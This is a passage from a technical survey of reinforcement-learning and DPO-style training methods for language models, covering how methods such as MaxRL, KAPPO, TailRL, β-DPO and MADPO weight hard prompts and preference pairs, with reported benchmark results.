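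Hard prompts are neglected because each prompt gets a small, fixed group of responses, not because unanimous groups are filtered out. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that the filter discards hard prompts and biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty ones, but a unanimous group adds nothing to the update even when it stays in the batch. Replacing unanimous groups with mixed ones divides the average update by the share of groups that are mixed. This divisor is the same for every prompt, so filtering makes each step larger and less noisy but, on average, doesn't change each prompt's relative share of the pressure.

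*Prompt replay* (2026) tries to reduce the same waste by storing the prompts with the strongest learning signal and reusing them. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline at first, but then levelled off and ended at a similar level to the baseline's.

Improving the model on hard prompts requires correct answers to learn from. *Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of samples, so a hard prompt can get more attempts than an easy one. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples in stages and stops at the first success. If every attempt fails, it replaces one failure with a correct answer that the model gave to the same prompt earlier. *PVPO* (2025) takes the missing solution from a larger model. This works even on problems that the model being trained would solve once in a billion attempts, but only if the larger model can solve them.

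The model can also learn something from wrong answers. Probabilities sum to one, so making wrong answers less likely makes correct ones more likely. Averaged over the policy's wrong answers, −∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) equals ∇p/(1 − p), a direction that raises the success rate p. If p is exactly zero, ∇p is also zero and the update is only noise. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2025) looks for a finer signal in groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong. According to Heckel and colleagues, it shapes the advantages of answers and tokens using entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty.

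### A bias in the groups that remain

When a hard prompt does produce a mixed group, the prompt looks easier than it is. With p = 0.01 and eight answers, as before, the true advantage of a correct answer (its reward minus the policy's average) is 0.99. But a mixed group contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125 and the centred advantage of a correct answer is at most 0.875. An easy prompt with a mixed group looks harder than it is, so the rare wrong answers get too small a penalty.

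*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any group size. If success rates are spread evenly, groups of up to eight that contain both correct and incorrect answers underestimate the advantages more than 63 percent of the time when the success rate p is below 0.5, and always when p is below one eighth. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error. At p = 0.01, the true z-score of a correct answer is 9.95, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65.

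The title overstates the case somewhat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bias exists only when mixed groups are considered alone. Averaged over all groups, including the unanimous ones, the group mean equals p, and subtracting it from the rewards shrinks the plain success-rate gradient by the same factor on every prompt. Hard prompts therefore already get their full share of that gradient, and correcting for the bias means choosing to give them more.

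Their correction keeps a running estimate C of the model's overall accuracy and compares it with each group's success rate p̂. On harder prompts, where p̂ is below C, it multiplies the advantages of correct answers by exp(|p̂ − C|) and those of wrong answers by exp(−|p̂ − C|), with a common scaling constant. On easier prompts it swaps the two factors. If C is 0.6 and one of eight answers is correct, that answer counts about 1.6 times as much as before and each wrong answer about 0.6 times as much.

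With GRPO, the correction raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 percent for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.6 to 52.5 percent for an eight-billion-parameter one. On MATH500, one of the five, the smaller model improved by 3.4 percent on the hardest problems and performed about the same on the rest, as it should if the correction shifts pressure towards hard prompts. With a fixed threshold of 0.5 in place of the running estimate, the smaller model averaged 47.8 percent, so favouring hard prompts produced more than half the gain even without the running estimate. Groups in which every answer fails still provide no training signal.

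### Weights that rise as success becomes rarer

With 0/1 rewards, each prompt contributes w(p) · ∇p to the average update, where p is the model's success rate on that prompt and w determines how strongly training pushes on hard prompts relative to easy ones. Ordinary training uses w = 1. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) propose w = 1/p in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. This weight comes from maximizing log p instead of p, since ∇ log p = ∇p/p. On the logarithmic scale, raising a success rate from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent.

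Their argument for the logarithm is that supervised learning already uses it. A classifier trained on labelled images maximizes the log-probability of the correct label, and reinforcement learning maximizes p only because developers can't compute log p for long sampled answers. The two objectives are related by the series

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary training keeps only the first term. The probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the k-th term rewards the policy for raising pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

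The resulting method, MaxRL, differs from GRPO in one line. It divides the centred rewards by the group's mean reward, where GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A lone success among eight answers gets an advantage of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. Because MaxRL skips groups with no success, its average weight is not quite 1/p but

(1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)) / p.

At p = 0.01, this is 6.8 for a group of eight and 72 for a group of 128, and it approaches 100 as the group grows. In ordinary training, extra samples only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also change the objective.

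Heckel and colleagues tested several weights that favour hard prompts. The table shows the push each weight produces, w(p) · p(1 − p), when groups are very large, in the simple policy with one adjustable log-odds per prompt.

| Method | Weight w(p) | Push at p = 0.05 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain success rate | 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
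| MaxRL, Linear-R | 1/p | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Sqrt-R | 1/(p√(1 − p)) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Plateau-R | 1/(2p(1 − p)) below p = 0.5, GRPO's above | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Uniform-R | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pass@4 | 4(1 − p)³ | 0.16 | 0.13 | under 0.001 |

On TinyZero, a set of arithmetic puzzles, all the methods performed alike for the first 150 to 200 steps. GRPO, RLOO and Uniform-R then levelled off near 74 percent, while Linear-R, Sqrt-R and Plateau-R climbed to about 80 percent. Three runs of Linear-R gave similar results. Many puzzles still had very low success rates late in training, and the asymmetric methods kept pushing on these. Uniform-R pushes at least as hard on such puzzles but doesn't ease off on the solved ones. Its lower score suggests that the balance between hard and easy prompts matters more than the size of the push on hard ones.

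The advantage shrank or vanished elsewhere. On GSM8K, with a Llama base model that started at 1.3 percent, Plateau-R finished slightly ahead of GRPO. After supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, the methods produced similar results, probably because there were few problems they would treat differently. In at least one of those runs, the model had almost no problems left that it solved only rarely.

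Heckel and colleagues also calculate which weight raises the success rate on one prompt fastest, holding the total weight ∫ w dp constant so that no method wins just by using larger weights. GRPO's weight requires the fewest updates, while Sqrt-R's requires the fewest samples, because the number of samples needed to find a success grows like 1/p when successes are rare. This fits the experiments, although the calculation assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others.

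Linear-R and MaxRL compute the same advantages except in groups where every answer fails. There, Linear-R gives each answer −1, and MaxRL does nothing. Tajwar and colleagues found that skipping these groups worked better. Heckel and colleagues found the opposite on TinyZero, where Plateau-R became less stable and scored lower without them, though it still beat GRPO. But on GSM8K they had to ignore these groups for the first 50 or 100 steps, because nearly every group failed and the failures dominated the gradient. The change in average weight hardly explains the disagreement, since at p = 0.01 with sixteen answers, including these groups raises Linear-R's average weight only from 14.0 to 14.9. The noise changes much more, and it may help or hurt depending on the task and the step size.

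*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a smaller change in the same direction. It keeps DAPO's filter and, in the groups that pass it, increases the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts.

### What MaxRL achieved

Tajwar and colleagues began with image classification, where they could compute log p exactly. Starting from a low success rate, ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress, while MaxRL with enough samples closely followed standard supervised training. This supports the claim that the objective, not just the sampling, limited ordinary reinforcement learning.

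They then trained a small model to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with four samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with sixteen beat GRPO with 128. They also trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, making 50 passes over the same problems. MaxRL learned more slowly at first, but RLOO and GRPO peaked after about ten passes, and MaxRL overtook them after about thirty. When the model had many attempts at each problem, MaxRL also stayed ahead, while the other two fell well below the starting model.

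The largest experiment used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and sixteen answers per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on the first attempt at each problem. When allowed many attempts, it also beat both GRPO and the starting model in seven of eight comparisons. If a perfect checker picked out the correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to get the same result.

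Extra pressure on hard prompts may not explain all of this. GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1, while MaxRL's falls to 1. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the extra weight on nearly solved problems contributes to GRPO's loss of variety when a dataset contains many such problems.

*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) used MaxRL's division by the mean to train a three-billion-parameter model to write formally verified programs. Early exploratory runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference in final performance between this method and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Giving failed answers partial credit, so that groups with no correct answers would still provide a training signal, repeatedly made the results worse.

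### Training for success in k attempts

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can also be the training objective. For a single prompt it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and its gradient is k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p. The factor multiplying ∇p is largest on prompts the model never solves and falls to zero on those it always solves. In the simple log-odds policy, the full gradient peaks at p = 1/(k + 1), or 20 percent for k = 4.

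Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, work out where this training ends when the objective includes a KL penalty. Suppose the reference policy solves a prompt with probability p₀. Of all the policies with success rate p, the closest to the reference keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, and the wrong answers in theirs. Its KL is

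p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

The slope of this expression in p is L(p) − L(p₀), where L(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds. At the optimal success rate p*, the marginal gain in pass@k equals the marginal cost of moving:

k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β · [L(p*) − L(p₀)].

Ordinary training is the case k = 1, where the left side is 1. It therefore reaches the same p* if it uses, on this prompt,

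β_eff = β / ( k(1 − p*)^(k−1) ).

So pass@k training is ordinary training with a separate KL weight for each prompt. Keeping the same β for every prompt and multiplying each prompt's rewards by k(1 − p*)^(k−1) has the same effect. For k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 if the model's success rate on the prompt ends at 10 percent, 1 if it ends at about 37 percent, and 0.004 if it ends at 90 percent.

The multiplier depends on the success rate at the end of training, so whether a hard prompt gains pressure depends on β.

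| β | Success rate before | After, ordinary | After, pass@4 | KL, ordinary | KL, pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.111 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.99 | 0.003 | under 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.51 | 4.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | over 0.999 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | under 0.001 |

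At β = 1, pass@4 training moves the hard prompt about twenty times as far as ordinary training does. At β = 0.1 it moves the hard prompt less than ordinary training does, because a policy that succeeds 51 percent of the time already has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. At both settings, pass@4 gives the hard prompt a larger share of the total movement, but in absolute terms it pushes harder only on prompts whose success rate stays below 37 percent.

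### KAPPO

Matrenok and colleagues turn the formula into a method called KAPPO. Before training, the reference policy answers each prompt many times. The developer estimates p₀ from the results, solves for p*, and then changes either the KL weight or the rewards on that prompt. After that, any ordinary training method can run, even one that samples a single answer per prompt. Earlier methods for pass@k needed at least k fresh answers at every step. (GRPO needs more care, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel a multiplier on 0/1 rewards.)

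The weak point is the estimate of p₀, especially on the prompts that matter most. If a prompt's true success rate is 1 percent, a bank of 64 reference answers will contain no successes 53 percent of the time, and the prompt will look impossible. Matrenok and colleagues list the bank's fixed size as a limitation.

They trained a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH and tested them on the 2026 AIME, a much harder competition held after both models were released. Training with k = 1 helped most on the first try, and its benefit shrank as the number of attempts grew. Models trained with k = 2 or 4 usually gained less on the first try, but they overtook the k = 1 models when given more attempts. The pattern held whether they built KAPPO on DPO or on a method that samples one answer per prompt. On the hardest MATH problems, the single-answer version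 performed about as well as a dedicated pass@k algorithm that sampled k answers at each step.

They also trained the Qwen3 model on LeetCode, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed, and evaluated it on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench v6. As the number of attempts grew, the starting model eventually caught up with the k = 1 versions, while the versions with larger k stayed further ahead of it.

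### Why single-try accuracy can fall

On any one prompt, pass@k and the plain success rate rise together, so the loss of first-try accuracy must come from how prompts affect one another. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) say two prompts interfere negatively if a small step that improves one makes the other worse. Formally, this means the inner product of their success-rate gradients is negative.

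If a training step raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 5 to 6 percent and lowers it on an easy one from 90 to 88 percent, the average success rate falls by half a point. But the average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points, because the easy prompt still succeeds within eight attempts almost every time. Pass@8 training would therefore take this step, even though ordinary training would not.

Barakat and colleagues observed this tradeoff in five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. After 500 steps of pass@8 training, pass@8 had risen from 83.8 to 85.5 percent, but first-try accuracy had fallen from 70.1 to 67.7 percent. The cosine between the two objectives' gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from about +0.03 to −0.25. In separate measurements on two larger models, the gradients from hard problems tended to oppose the average gradient, while those from easy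 problems tended to align with it. Those measurements excluded medium-difficulty problems, so they probably overstate how often the conflict occurs in a full dataset.

The conflict depends on how steeply the weight falls as p rises. Between p = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the pass@8 weight drops by a factor of about nine million, so training does almost nothing to protect accuracy on the easy prompt. MaxRL's weight, with sixteen answers, drops by a factor of about 13. This may explain why MaxRL could favour hard prompts without losing first-try accuracy. Barakat and colleagues suggest clipping the weights, or checking whether the low-success prompts conflict with the rest before choosing a large k.

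### Rare successes that teach the wrong thing

All these weights depend only on the success rate. That rate may be low because the problem is hard but learnable, because the problem is unanswerable, or because the answer key is wrong.

An impossible problem does little damage under MaxRL or pass@k, since it produces no successes and wastes only the samples. Under Linear-R, it adds noise every time it comes up in training. A wrong answer key is worse, because the checker rewards the model for reproducing the mistake. If one answer in sixteen matches the key, that answer's advantage is +15 under MaxRL, +3.9 under GRPO and +0.94 with centring alone.

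Lucky guesses have the same effect. Suppose a checker accepts 1 percent of wrong solutions, perhaps because they reach the right number by faulty reasoning. About 1 percent of the rewarded answers are flawed if the policy truly solves the problem half the time, but about half are flawed if it truly solves the problem only 1 percent of the time. Weights that rise as success becomes rarer therefore amplify the least reliable rewards the most. Yang adds that the optimizer's momentum may keep applying the update from one rare success through many later steps that provide no signal of their own.

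Preference training provides direct evidence that difficult examples can do harm. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a preference dataset, measured the loss on the other half, and called the pairs with a high loss difficult. Across four models of seven to nine billion parameters, including the difficult pairs in DPO training lowered the win rate by 9.4 percent. Dropping them raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent over standard DPO.

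Gao and colleagues argue that these pairs exceed the model's capacity, because the best share of the data to keep grew from 64 percent for a three-billion-parameter model to 81 percent for a fourteen-billion one. To test whether bad labels were to blame, they reversed the labels on the most difficult 40 percent of pairs, which did not help. That result rules out most of these labels being backwards, but they could still be close to random, since reversing random labels leaves them random. The harm was also greater on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than on a cleaner dataset.

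A difficult pair in this sense differs from a prompt with a low success rate. The model may be able to write either answer easily but still fail to predict which one the annotator chose, as can happen on a disputed prompt. The study therefore doesn't contradict MaxRL's results on mathematics. It is a reason not to apply the rule "push harder where the model does badly" to preference data, where doing badly may only mean disagreeing with an unreliable label.

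### Rewards with no clear line between success and failure

The weight 1/p needs a definition of success. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend MaxRL to rewards between 0 and 1 by treating every threshold τ as a separate pass mark. Their method, TailRL, maximizes

∫₀¹ log P(r > τ) dτ.

A pass mark that the policy rarely reaches gets a large weight, just as a rarely solved problem does in MaxRL. With 0/1 rewards, all the pass marks are equivalent and the two methods are the same.

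The answers in a group that exceed a pass mark split the credit for it equally. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. All four share the credit up to 0.2, three share it from 0.2 to 0.4, and two share it from 0.4 to 0.5. The best answer receives all the credit from 0.5 to 0.9. The credits come to 0.05, 0.12, 0.17 and 0.57, so the best answer receives 63 percent of the total. It would receive 45 percent if credit were proportional to reward.

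The gains were largest where high rewards were possible but rare. In a maze task, the starting models found a shortest path between 0.01 and 1 percent of the time. Only TailRL could learn reliably from the weakest of these models; GRPO and RLOO could not. With stronger starting models, the three methods performed similarly. In a task that required clicking the right item on a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar first-try accuracy, but TailRL needed four or eight attempts to match the success rate RLOO reached in 1,024 attempts.

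In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained to rewrite programs to run faster. Incorrect programs received no reward and correct ones received a reward equal to their speedup, so copying the original gave a reward of 1. Before training, only 2.1 percent of the rewrites were both correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original. More than 98 percent of their programs passed the tests, but their average reward was just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote programs that failed more often, yet its average reward was 2.92, even though average reward is what RLOO maximizes. GRPO and RLOO gave the rare faster rewrites too little weight for the model to learn to do better than copying.

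A program computed the reward in all of these tasks. A learned reward raises two difficulties. The first is error at the top of the scale, where Fu and colleagues found that reward-model scores carried little information about quality. TailRL gives the highest-scoring answer sole credit for its lead over the next one, and with a reward model that lead may be a scoring error.

The second difficulty is that a learned reward doesn't identify the hard prompts. Its average level on a prompt is arbitrary, and centring removes that level from Ramasubramanian and colleagues' credits. The credits still scale with the spread of the rewards, so if the rewards on the meal plan (prompt B) vary four times as much as those on the punctuation exercise (prompt A) and their distributions have the same shape, TailRL pushes four times as hard on the meal plan. Converting rewards to ranks doesn't identify the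 hard prompts either. KAPPO's version for graded rewards converts them to quantile rewards, and without ties its optimum is then equally far from the reference policy on every prompt. Its LiveCodeBench results therefore come mainly from a stronger preference for the best programs within each problem. Where many programs fail every test, the ties can even weaken the push on hard problems, as they do in QRPO.

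To favour hard prompts under a learned reward, a developer would first have to define success on each one, for instance as beating a fixed answer of known quality. None of the experiments with TailRL or KAPPO did this.

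## Setting the strength separately for each preference pair

KAPPO can give each prompt its own β because the developer first measures how often the model succeeds on it. Ordinary preference data don't include success rates, only which of two answers an annotator chose. Several methods still vary training strength from pair to pair, usually according to how much the two answers seem to differ. Since preference datasets often contain only one pair per prompt, these methods often vary the strength between prompts too.

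### How DPO learns from pairs

These methods modify DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO needs no separate reward model and samples no answers during training. It uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, that reward must be

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

As before, Z(x) cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. Write y_w for the preferred answer, y_l for the rejected one, and

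h = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

for the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The policy then implies a reward gap of βh between them and, by the Bradley–Terry model, a probability σ(βh) that an annotator would choose y_w. DPO minimizes −log σ(βh), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

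### Why papers disagree about β

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a low β as aggressive and a high one as cautious, while *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger β as giving stronger updates. Each description is right about one of β's two effects.

The first effect is to change the optimal shift in log-odds, which is h = Δr/β for a true reward gap of Δr. Suppose annotators choose one answer 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. With β = 0.1, the optimal shift is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. With β = 0.3, it is about 3.3, which multiplies them by about 28.

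β also affects the gradient. A label favouring y_w pushes h upward with weight β · σ(−βh), so with the larger β this weight starts three times as high and falls sooner as h grows.

| Shift in log-odds so far (h) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 6.9 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.001 |

In general, a small increase in β strengthens the push on a pair when the policy's implied probability for the preferred answer is below about 78 percent, and weakens it above that.

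Which effect matters more depends on whether β is the same for all pairs. If it is, tripling β hardly changes the first steps, because AdamW largely cancels a constant rescaling of the gradient. The remaining effect is a shorter distance to the optimum, so a larger global β is more cautious. If β varies within a batch, AdamW can't cancel the differences, and a pair with three times the β starts with three times the influence.

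With only one label per pair, the optimum may not be finite. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) cites an earlier argument that unanimous labels imply an infinite reward gap, so DPO keeps raising h. In that case, β determines how soon the upward pressure on h weakens, but nothing in the loss stops it completely.

### The warning from β-DPO

Wu and colleagues first experimented with two kinds of pairs. The low-gap pairs came from Anthropic's dialogue data. To make the high-gap pairs, they replaced the rejected answers in those pairs with answers from a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42 to 33 percent on low-gap data, while a higher β tended to help on high-gap data. They concluded that β should rise with the gap.

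Their method measures the gap differently, as the reward gap that the policy itself currently implies, M = β₀h, where β₀ is the usual β. The most direct version gives pair i

β_i = β₀ · [1 + α(M_i − M₀)],

where M₀ is a running average of the gaps and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Wu and colleagues warned against this per-pair version. They trained on a mixture with 40 percent high-gap pairs, where plain DPO had a win rate of 29.15 percent. Per-pair adjustment cut it to 16.82 percent, while using the batch's average gap to set one β for the whole batch raised it to 34.92 percent. Per-pair adjustment also widened the spread of the gaps after training, which they read as a sign that it magnifies outliers.

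Another possible cause of the collapse is that the formula can make β negative, in which case training favours the rejected answer. This happens when a pair's gap is more than 1/α below the average. Wu and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.6 and 1.0, which puts the threshold 1.0 to 1.7 below the average. Adding high-gap pairs raises the average and leaves more of the other pairs below that threshold, which may be why the collapse came in the mixture with the most high-gap pairs.

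Rho warns that the batch-level version can also produce a negative β. This should happen less often, because averaging over 64 randomly chosen pairs makes β fluctuate only about an eighth as much. But averaging also loses most of the distinction between pairs, since easy and hard pairs in the same batch get the same β. The method also filters each batch, keeping 80 percent of the pairs and favouring those with typical gaps. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 51.5 percent with DPO, 55.2 with the varying β alone, 53.4 with the filter alone and 57.1 with both. For a 410-million-parameter model, the filter helped more than the varying β. These gains are evidence for adjusting β during training and removing pairs with unusual gaps, but they are little evidence for varying the pressure between pairs according to the size of their gaps.

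### Smaller steps and outside measurements

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) returned to per-pair adjustment with a different measurement in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates how the current policy would differ if training had used a slightly smaller or larger β. This needs no extra training, because mixing the next-token scores of the policy and the reference approximates both alternatives. If the preferred answer's odds against the rejected one improve steadily as β falls, the pair gets the smaller β, β/(1 + ε). If they improve as β rises, it gets the larger one, β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The average β across the batch then becomes the starting β for the next step.

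Pairs that got the larger β had smaller implied reward gaps on average, so ε-DPO adjusts β in the opposite direction to β-DPO. Lee and colleagues suspect that per-pair β-DPO failed because it gave confusing pairs too little weight in the gradient and used the policy's own gap as a measure of quality. In their example, the policy strongly favoured the rejected answer to a question about baking baguettes, although that answer introduced a guide without including one. β-DPO would treat this as a closely matched pair.

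On AlpacaEval 2, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-corrected win rate of 46.4 percent with ε-DPO, 43.4 with β-DPO and 40.3 with DPO. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 36.7 with ε-DPO and 32.6 with DPO. Using ε-DPO instead of DPO raised a Mistral model's score from 26.8 to 35.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2, but only from 16.3 to 17.2 on Arena-Hard, where several other methods did better.

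The gains Lee and colleagues report probably come mostly from the automatic schedule for a shared β, rather than from the per-pair control they credit. With ε = 0.01, the β of any two pairs in a batch can differ by at most 2 percent. The shared starting value can move much further. One pass through about 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 takes about 470 steps, and a change of 1 percent at each step could alter β by a factor of about a hundred.

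*AdaDPO* (2026) also limits the adjustment, capping its multiplier on β at 2, and SP²DPO keeps β between 0.03 and 0.3. SP²DPO and Rho's method also fix their measurements before training the policy, so a pair's weight can't affect the measurement that determines it. But an outside measurement is not enough by itself. When Wu and colleagues replaced the policy's gap with scores from two separate reward models, per-pair adjustment no longer caused a collapse but still scored about 1 and 5 points below a constant β.

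### Margin-adaptive DPO favours small gaps

Rho's margin-adaptive DPO (MADPO) trains a reward model on the preference data and uses its score gap, or margin, on each pair to set a coefficient c. The coefficient is above 1 for margins below a threshold and below 1 for margins above it. For small margins, the optimal implied reward gap is c times the reward model's margin, which moves the optimum as far as dividing β by c would.

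At a margin of 0.5, annotators should choose the better answer 62 percent of the time. With c = 4, the policy learns a gap of 2, as if they chose it 88 percent of the time. MADPO does this by reweighting the labels. A label that agrees with the reward model counts 1.4 times as much as in DPO, and one that contradicts it counts 0.32 times as much. The amplification therefore comes largely from giving less weight to labels that contradict the reward model.

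Rho leaves strongly contradictory labels at full weight, because the formula would otherwise make their weights extremely large. For large margins, the reduction is much weaker than the coefficient suggests. The loss implies that, above the threshold, the target can fall only about log 2, or 0.69, below the reward model's margin, however small c is, so a margin of 7 becomes at least 6.3.

Rho trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts and reported net win rates, meaning wins minus losses as a percentage of comparisons. MADPO beat DPO by 31 to 35 points, depending on the sampling temperature, and β-DPO by 2 to 11. It beat IPO, which gives every pair the same target, by 65 to 68. Against the starting model, amplifying small margins without reducing large ones scored 80 to 83 percent, reducing large margins alone scored 48 to 52, and DPO scored 42 to 45. Rho stresses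 that these large effects come from one model family and one task.

### SP²DPO favours serious differences

He and colleagues had three language models judge how large the difference in each pair was and how confident they were that the recorded preference was right, both from 0 to 1. The judges also put the difference into a category, such as safety, factual accuracy or style, but the category doesn't enter the formula

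β_i = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence.

A dangerous error with size 0.9 and confidence 0.9 gets β = 0.25, while a doubtful style difference with size 0.2 and confidence 0.5 gets β = 0.057. The initial push on the error is therefore 4.4 times as strong, which matches the aim of enforcing serious differences more strongly. At the optimum, however, these values of β reduce the relative emphasis on the error. If the true reward gaps are 4 and 0.4, a constant β would shift the log-odds ten times as far for the error as for the style difference. With these values of β, the optimal shifts are 16 and 7, so the error's shift is only 2.3 times as large.

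The results were mixed. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Model | DPO, best of three β values | SP²DPO, best version | SP²DPO, all judges combined | Random β for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45 | 7.55 | 6.82 | 6.02 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08 | 42.15 | 41.02 | 39.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57 | 31.23 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80 | 34.19 | 34.19 | 32.02 |

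He and colleagues chose the best version of SP²DPO by its score on this same benchmark, and they had more candidates to choose from than they did for DPO. Both choices favour SP²DPO in the comparison. The combined version, which they recommend as the default, scored slightly below tuned DPO on all three models they tested it on. It beat random values of β on all three, so the judgements carried useful information, but not enough to improve on a single well-chosen β.

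### Small gaps, large gaps and noise

The table compares how each rule treats a pair with a small gap, relative to a constant β.

| Method | Source of the gap | Push at the start | Shift at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO, per pair | The policy itself | Weaker | Larger |
| ε-DPO | The policy's response to a change in β | Slightly stronger | Slightly smaller |
| MADPO | A reward model | Stronger | Larger |
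| SP²DPO | Language-model judges | Weaker | Larger |

Some of the disagreement comes from the two effects of β, but the methods also have different goals. β-DPO, ε-DPO and MADPO are designed to learn more from closely matched pairs, while SP²DPO is designed to learn more from pairs with clear and serious differences. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which trains a safety filter for Chinese text, follows β-DPO in raising β on pairs that the model already separates well, to prevent over-optimization.

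Under the Bradley–Terry model, 38 percent of labels favour the worse answer when the true reward gap is 0.5, compared with 2 percent when it is 4. With one label per pair, giving more weight to small gaps therefore amplifies the labels most likely to be wrong. SP²DPO treats doubtful labels as noise and reduces their influence, whereas ε-DPO assumes that a confusing pair usually has a correct label that the policy has yet to learn. MADPO relies on the reward model to average out errors across many pairs, which makes it safer to amplify small gaps, provided the reward model ranks the two answers correctly.

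β-DPO assumes that closely matched pairs are informative and that very large gaps encourage overfitting. One of its own experiments sits awkwardly with this. Dropping the fifth of the pairs with the largest gradients, which have the smallest gaps, improved the model more than the other filters that Wu and colleagues tried. They suggest that many of these pairs had reversed labels.

We cannot tell from win–loss labels which assumption is right. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives each prompt a noise level q, so that the probability of choosing the better answer is σ(Δr/q). A 62 percent preference fits a gap Δr of 0.5 with q = 1 and a gap of 2 with q = 4. In the first case the better answer is only slightly better, while in the second it is much better but the annotators are unreliable. The second prompt has more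 room for improvement, even though annotators choose the better answer equally often in both cases.

Khorasani and colleagues use annotators' ratings of how strong each preference is. Their loss is −log σ((βh − m)/q), where the margin m grows with the rated strength and a small network predicts q, which lies between ½ and 2, from the prompt. The margin sets how large an implied gap the policy should reach, and q sets how sharply the loss responds around that point, so a single number no longer controls both.

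A version that also corrects for length gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model a win rate of 21.6 percent on AlpacaEval, compared with 16.4 percent for DPO and 15.3 percent for SimPO. The length correction may account for part of that gain. The fitted q also doesn't measure annotator noise alone, because Khorasani and colleagues estimate it from the errors of auxiliary models, which can be wrong about a prompt for other reasons.

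## Overoptimization when small score differences are amplified

Errors in preference labels carry over into the reward model, so its scores combine true quality with error. When the answers to a prompt are about equally good, error accounts for most of the difference between their scores. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation then makes these differences as large as those on other prompts, and training may optimize for the error.

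### What a small spread contains

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write the reward of answer i as

r_i = f_i + ε_i,

where f_i is its true quality and ε_i an error with variance τ². If the two are independent, the rewards in a group have variance of about Var(f) + τ². Division gives every prompt's advantages a variance of 1, and the error's share of it is τ²/(Var(f) + τ²).

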